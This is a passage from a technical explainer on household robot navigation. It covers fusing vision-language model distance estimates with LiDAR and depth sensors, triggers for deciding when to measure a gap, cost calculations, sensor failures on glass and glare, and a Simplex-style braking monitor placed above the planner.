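In the last row, an overconfident model cancels out a correct measurement and the robot enters. In the first row, the model's uncertainty is realistic, so its estimate adds almost nothing to the sensor reading. Fusion is most useful when the two sources are about equally precise, as they may be for a distant object that the sensor barely detects.

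*NavPatch* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot that uses a vision-language model to correct its obstacle map but measures positions with sensors. Every five seconds, the model looks at the camera image and lists objects that the map handles badly. It can add an obstacle the map lacks, such as a cable on the floor, remove one the robot may drive through, such as a curtain, or extend the forbidden area around a traffic cone. Other networks find the object in the image, and LiDAR and a depth camera supply its position. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 43 of 50 trials (86%), compared with 70% for a version that applied each correction immediately.

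Still, 40.7% of the corrections did not match any object that needed them at that position. Many of these errors came from the object-detection network and involved distant objects, often outside the robot's path, where they did no harm. Removals are the most dangerous corrections because a wrong name can delete a real obstacle that the sensor has found. A cautious builder could let the model add obstacles but never remove them, though the robot would then detour around curtains.

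### "Seeing Is Not Measuring"

Grange and Glantz tested a similar division of labour using only camera images. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a set of software tools and left the arithmetic to them. To find the distance between a sofa and a television, the model goes through these steps:

1. It calls a detector, which draws a three-dimensional box around the sofa in a picture that shows it well.
2. It calls a tool that uses the known camera position to place this box in a map of the room.
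3. It does the same for the television.
4. It calls a tool that calculates the distance between the nearest surfaces of the two boxes.

The model passes only object names between tools and never handles coordinates. The last step takes the distance between the boxes' centres and subtracts the part that lies inside each box to get the distance between their surfaces. Even with perfectly placed boxes, distances between centres differed from the reference answers by 0.64 m on average, while distances between surfaces differed by only 0.08 m.

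Grange and Glantz then swapped the detector and kept everything else the same. The scores are mean relative accuracy, where 1 is best.

| Source of the boxes | Distance score | Average distance error | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.46 | 0.94 m | 0.58 |
| WildDet3D | 0.74 | 0.48 m | 0.61 |
| Cube R-CNN | 0.32 | 1.25 m | 0.34 |
| OVMono3D | 0.26 | 1.56 m | Not reported |
| Flat boxes and a depth network | 0.32 | 29.8 m | 0.34 |
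| True boxes | 0.94 | 0.13 m | 0.97 |

WildDet3D, the strongest detector, greatly improved the distance estimates, but the weaker detectors made the answers worse than using no tools. The average of 29.8 m comes from a few absurd values, the worst over 10 km, which a simple plausibility check would have removed.

Size estimates hardly improved even with WildDet3D, because they are read directly off the box, whose longest side was typically 14% wrong. The distance between two well-separated objects depends mostly on their centres, so an imprecise box affects it less. Measuring a narrow gap is probably more like estimating size, since a few centimetres at the edge of the chair's box can determine whether the robot fits.

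With true boxes, a script that called the tools in a fixed order scored 0.97 on distances, and the model scored only 0.03 lower when it chose the calls itself. The gap was much larger on questions of direction, such as whether the dresser is to the left or right of someone who stands by one object and faces another. The script answered all of these correctly, and the model answered 80% correctly. On 23% of the questions, the model called no tool and answered from the pictures. It skipped the measurement when a question looked easy, which is also the weakness of the fallback design.

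Cube R-CNN also failed to find at least one of the two objects in 15% of the distance questions, and the model then guessed. A robot's planner could mistake this guess for a measurement. Ordinary software should therefore call the tool whenever the robot needs a distance, and report a failure when a box is missing.

The gains may be somewhat overstated. Grange and Glantz used the true boxes to pick the best picture of each object, and the tool-using model saw only one or two pictures while the unaided model saw 16. They also tested the tools with only one small model.

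All of these tools take their scale from the appearance of objects, and even the best average error, 0.48 m, is more than two thirds of the robot's required width. A physical sensor would remove the scale problem. If it measures ranges r₁ and r₂ to the two edges of the gap, and θ is the angle between these directions, the width is

w = √(r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·cos θ)

With both ranges at 2.00 m and an angle of 19.3°, the gap is 0.67 m wide, regardless of the chair's height. If both ranges are 2 cm too long, the width changes by less than 1 cm. The sensor's beam spacing matters more. Beams 1° apart are 3.5 cm apart at 2 m, so the last beam to hit the chair may be up to 3.5 cm inside its edge, making the gap look wider by the same amount.

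### Better triggers

Three kinds of trigger do not depend on the model's own confidence.

| Measure when | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The calibrated interval contains the width the robot needs | Errors of the size seen in calibration | Larger errors, and new conditions |
| The model and a sensor disagree by more than their usual errors | Repeated mistakes, and some sensor failures | Errors that both share, and small errors |
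| The scene lies outside the calibration conditions | Cases in which the interval means little | Changes that the software cannot detect |

The interval in the first row has to come from measured errors. With margins as wide as those Lieu and colleagues needed on sidewalks, the interval would contain 0.70 m at nearly every gap between pieces of furniture, so the robot would almost always measure. Measuring that often is right for estimates of this quality, but it means the estimates save few measurements.

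Disagreement between the model and a sensor works best as a trigger when the sensor runs all the time. If the model estimates that a glass door is 2 m away and LiDAR measures 6 m, the planner should brake for the nearer distance. The tolerance must exceed the model's ordinary error to avoid constant alarms, so this trigger catches only large errors.

The calibration conditions are the easiest to check in software. A robot can compare its focal length, image size, brightness, model version and type of obstacle with those in the calibration set. If any current condition is new, the robot measures with a sensor regardless of the uncertainty interval.

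A trigger can also break the guarantee of conformal prediction. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Look Again Before You Abstain* for claims that an object is present in a picture. Their software scores how strongly the image supports each claim and rejects claims below a calibrated threshold. It had to reject 82% of claims to keep the share of false ones under 5%. When they let the software zoom in on parts of the picture and keep the highest score, the scores of some false claims rose too. The old threshold then accepted too many false claims, which broke the guarantee in almost every test.

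Their remedy is to fix the rule for looking again in advance and to calibrate on the final scores, whether or not the software zoomed in. With false claims limited to 10%, the software could then accept 32% of claims, compared with 23% without a second look. A robot builder who adds the rule "drive closer and ask again if the interval contains 0.70 m" would likewise have to run that whole procedure on the measured gaps and calibrate on the final estimates.

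Some robots choose a sensor according to the task. *MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the instruction, looks at the picture and picks a thermal camera, a microphone array, a radar or no extra sensor. For "pick up the hot drink", it chooses the thermal camera and overlays the reading on the drinks in the image. The robot succeeded in 76.4% of trials, compared with 33.3% for a version that received raw readings from every sensor at once. An extra round of training on synthetic data raised the robot's success rate to 80.6%.

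However, that choice does not depend on uncertainty. "Go to the kitchen" contains no word that calls for a measurement, but the route may include a narrow gap. A simple rule based on the movement would be safer, such as measuring before every passage narrower than 1.5 m on the map.

### The gap as a decision

The robot can enter the gap, take a detour, or measure first and then decide. Suppose that a detour costs 20 s, a measurement 3 s, and a collision 600 s of somebody's time to free the robot and put the furniture right. If p is the chance that the gap is too narrow, and the sensor is always right, the expected costs are

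enter: 600·p
detour: 20
measure: 3 + 20·p

The table uses three of the probabilities from the earlier example and adds a gap that is almost certainly too narrow.

| Chance that the gap is too narrow | Enter | Detour | Measure first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (as the model claims) | 0.02 s | 20 s | 3.0 s | Enter |
| 2.3% | 14 s | 20 s | 3.5 s | Measure |
| 31% (with the true errors) | 186 s | 20 s | 9.2 s | Measure |
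| 95% | 570 s | 20 s | 22 s | Detour |

In general, with M for the cost of measuring, D for the detour and C for the collision, measuring is cheapest when

M / (C − D) < p < 1 − M / D

which here means between 0.5% and 85%. The overconfident model claims a risk far below that range, so the robot enters without measuring. Its true expected cost is 186 s, about 20 times the cost of measuring first. If the sensor is already running, M is close to zero and measuring is always worthwhile.

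A real sensor sometimes reports that a narrow gap is wide enough. If this happens with probability q, the cost of measuring becomes

M + p·(1 − q)·D + p·q·C

At p = 31%, measuring is still better than a detour only if q is below about 6%. An ordinary wooden chair should meet this condition, but a glass table might not.

These penalties are suitable only for lost time and damaged furniture. If a child might be sitting on the chair, the planner should first rule out every action whose risk of injury exceeds a fixed limit, then compare penalties among the rest.

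### Where sensors fail

Most of a LiDAR pulse can pass through a window pane, in which case the sensor reports the distance to whatever is behind the glass. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) compares two maps of a place with several glass doors. In the map built from raw depth readings, the doors appeared as openings, and the planner drew a path through them. After software had filled in the glass, the planner found a safe route. A mirror reflects the pulse onto another surface, so the sensor reports an object as if it were behind the mirror.

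A vision model that recognises glass can correct the sensor's errors. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to mark glass in the camera image, and LiDAR readings from the surrounding frame to locate the pane. The software rejects a pane if its orientation does not fit the perspective of its edges in the image, and later deletes any pane that new views contradict. Over 2.1 km of driving, the version with an ordinary camera found 82% of the glass, compared with 61% and 44% for two earlier methods, and produced far fewer false obstacles. The version with a panoramic camera found 85%.

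Those figures were calculated with space divided into cubes 1 m wide. At this resolution, the panoramic version's map contained on average 89% of the glass within 2 m of the robot at any moment, compared with 81% for 0.5 m cubes. This is enough to keep a robot away from most glass walls, but not to judge whether it fits between two of them. Guo and colleagues did not measure how many collisions the system prevents.

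Shiny floors can cause errors in depth cameras that project an infrared pattern. In *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, Tsai (2026) found that 45.2% of such a camera's readings were wrong under severe glare, compared with 1.2% without glare. The errors put false obstacles on the map. Tsai trained a small network to predict how reliable each pixel's depth is. Readings with low scores neither add an obstacle nor mark the floor as free, so the area stays unknown and the planner avoids it. Collisions fell from 14 in 98 runs to 1 in 105, and the success rate rose from 29% to 91%. The tests used one robot and one type of camera.

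In Tsai's tests, filling in missing sensor readings with a network's guesses was less safe than leaving them unknown. Two networks that filled them in marked 8.4% and 6.5% of the occupied area as free, compared with 1.8% for the method that left them unknown. But leaving too much unknown also causes failures. A robot using a strict filter that rejected most doubtful readings reached the goal in only 55% of runs. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps every valid reading and uses estimated depth only where readings are missing.

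Depth cameras also lose precision with distance. Tsai's formula for the camera's uncertainty gives about 0.6 cm at 1 m, 1.8 cm at 2 m and 10 cm at 5 m, because the main term grows with the square of the distance. A robot that measures a gap from across the room may have to measure it again from closer.

Some small proximity sensors in robot hands judge distance by how much light comes back, so dark objects mislead them. *Reflectance Estimation for Proximity Sensing by Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested whether a model can supply the missing reflectance. GPT-4 estimated it from an object's name alone with a mean error of 14.7%, and CLIP estimated it from pictures with a mean error of 11.8%. Returned light falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a reflectance estimate that is 15% too high makes the distance estimate only about 7% too long.

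### Robots that lose a sensor

Adding a sensor to a learned controller does not always make it safer. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) trained several models to turn images and instructions directly into driving commands. In simulation, the robot had to keep moving among obstacles without a collision. GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 8% of runs with colour images alone, 30% with depth added, and 58% with both depth and LiDAR added. π0.5 improved from 15% to 30% with depth, but fell to 8% when it also received LiDAR.

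When Salimpour and Hazara blanked out the LiDAR input of the best GR00T version, the robot often collided or stopped early. The controller depended on the sensor and could not replace it, so sensor loss needs its own alarm outside the learned controller. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), a flying robot responded well to losing its active camera. It stopped moving forward, turned until another camera faced the goal, and continued.

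Tests on recorded data can also be misleading about which sensor matters. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for a Mobile Robot Using CNN-Based Sensor Fusion* (2025), colour images looked more informative than depth in offline tests, but a small robot drove better with depth alone than with colour alone.

In tests where robots searched for objects in simulated homes, *ERA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the depth sensor of an existing system, VLFM, with the output of a depth network. The estimates were off by only about 10% on average, but the success rate fell from 68.2% to 10.8%. Slightly different estimates of the same wall or table accumulated on the map, thickening the obstacles until the passages between them closed. The robot then stopped because the map showed nowhere left to explore.

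Two changes recovered most of the loss without improving the depth estimates. Later views could erase an obstacle if they showed free space there, and the robot kept moving to new viewpoints when it seemed boxed in. VLFM's success rate rose to 61.7%. ERA, a complete system built on these ideas, reached 70.1% with estimated depth and 70.7% with a sensor. On a real robot with one camera, it found the object in 11 of 12 runs.

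This suggests that a robot can finish many tasks without a ranging sensor if it can look repeatedly and correct its map, but it does not show that the robot can do so safely. ERA also learns from failed forward steps, which would be collisions in a home, and a run counts as a success if the robot stops within 1 m of the object, no matter how many times it touched something on the way.

### A simple monitor above the planner

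Builders can limit the damage from wrong estimates with the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

On the household robot, the complex controller is the planner with its vision-language model, and the simple one applies the brakes. The monitor reads the ranging sensor and lets the planner drive only while the robot could still brake in time. It uses the earlier braking rule, with the time T until the next check added to the reaction time t:

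d > v · (T + t) + v² / (2a)

Here d is the sensor's distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. At 0.5 m/s, with 0.1 s for each of the two times and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the monitor brakes at 0.225 m. The formula does not include the vision-language model's response time, so a slow answer cannot delay the stop.

A safety filter intervenes more gently. It passes on the planner's command if that command is safe, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. A simple filter for speed is

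v = min(v_plan, k · (d − d_min))

With k = 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.10 m, the robot may drive at 0.5 m/s when the obstacle is 0.60 m away and at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.30 m away. As long as the motors follow the command, the robot never comes closer than 0.10 m to a stationary obstacle. Engineers call more general versions of this rule control barrier functions.

If the robot drives towards a gap that is too narrow, a monitor makes it stop in front of the chair, back out and take the detour. This loses perhaps 35 s instead of 600 s. Measuring the gap in advance is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it is too narrow exceeds 20%, compared with 0.5% without the monitor.

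The monitor protects only against obstacles that its sensor detects. A scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane near the floor misses a tabletop, and LiDAR can miss glass for the monitor just as it can for the planner. The vision-language model can help by adding obstacles that the sensor missed, but it should not be able to remove one that the sensor detected.

### When no measurement is possible

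The mildest response is to slow down. When more than 40% of the pixels are unreliable, Tsai's robot lowers its top speed from 0.50 to 0.15 m/s. At the lower speed, it would collide with 9% of the kinetic energy it has at 0.50 m/s, and it has more time to collect better readings.

The robot can also look again, preferably from much closer. Huang and colleagues found that depth errors are similar in neighbouring views, so a small step sideways adds little information, while approaching the object reduces the error in metres. Their robot stops at its target only if a view from another position agrees with the current one.

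Touch works on surfaces where cameras and lasers fail. Guo and colleagues mention earlier systems that confirm suspected glass by touching it, or by combining a time-of-flight sensor with ultrasound, which glass reflects. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. A slow robot could push a chair to find out whether it will slide, but only after checking that nobody is sitting on it.

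The robot may also ask a person for help. Asking about the width would only produce another estimate by eye, so it is better to ask the person to move the chair. Gao and colleagues note that needing help less often can reduce costs, but caution that a robot may become unsafe without necessary help.

If nobody answers, the robot should stop, and its builder has to decide where. A robot that stops in front of the gap only fails its task, but in a doorway it may block the way out, and a drone has to land before it can stop.
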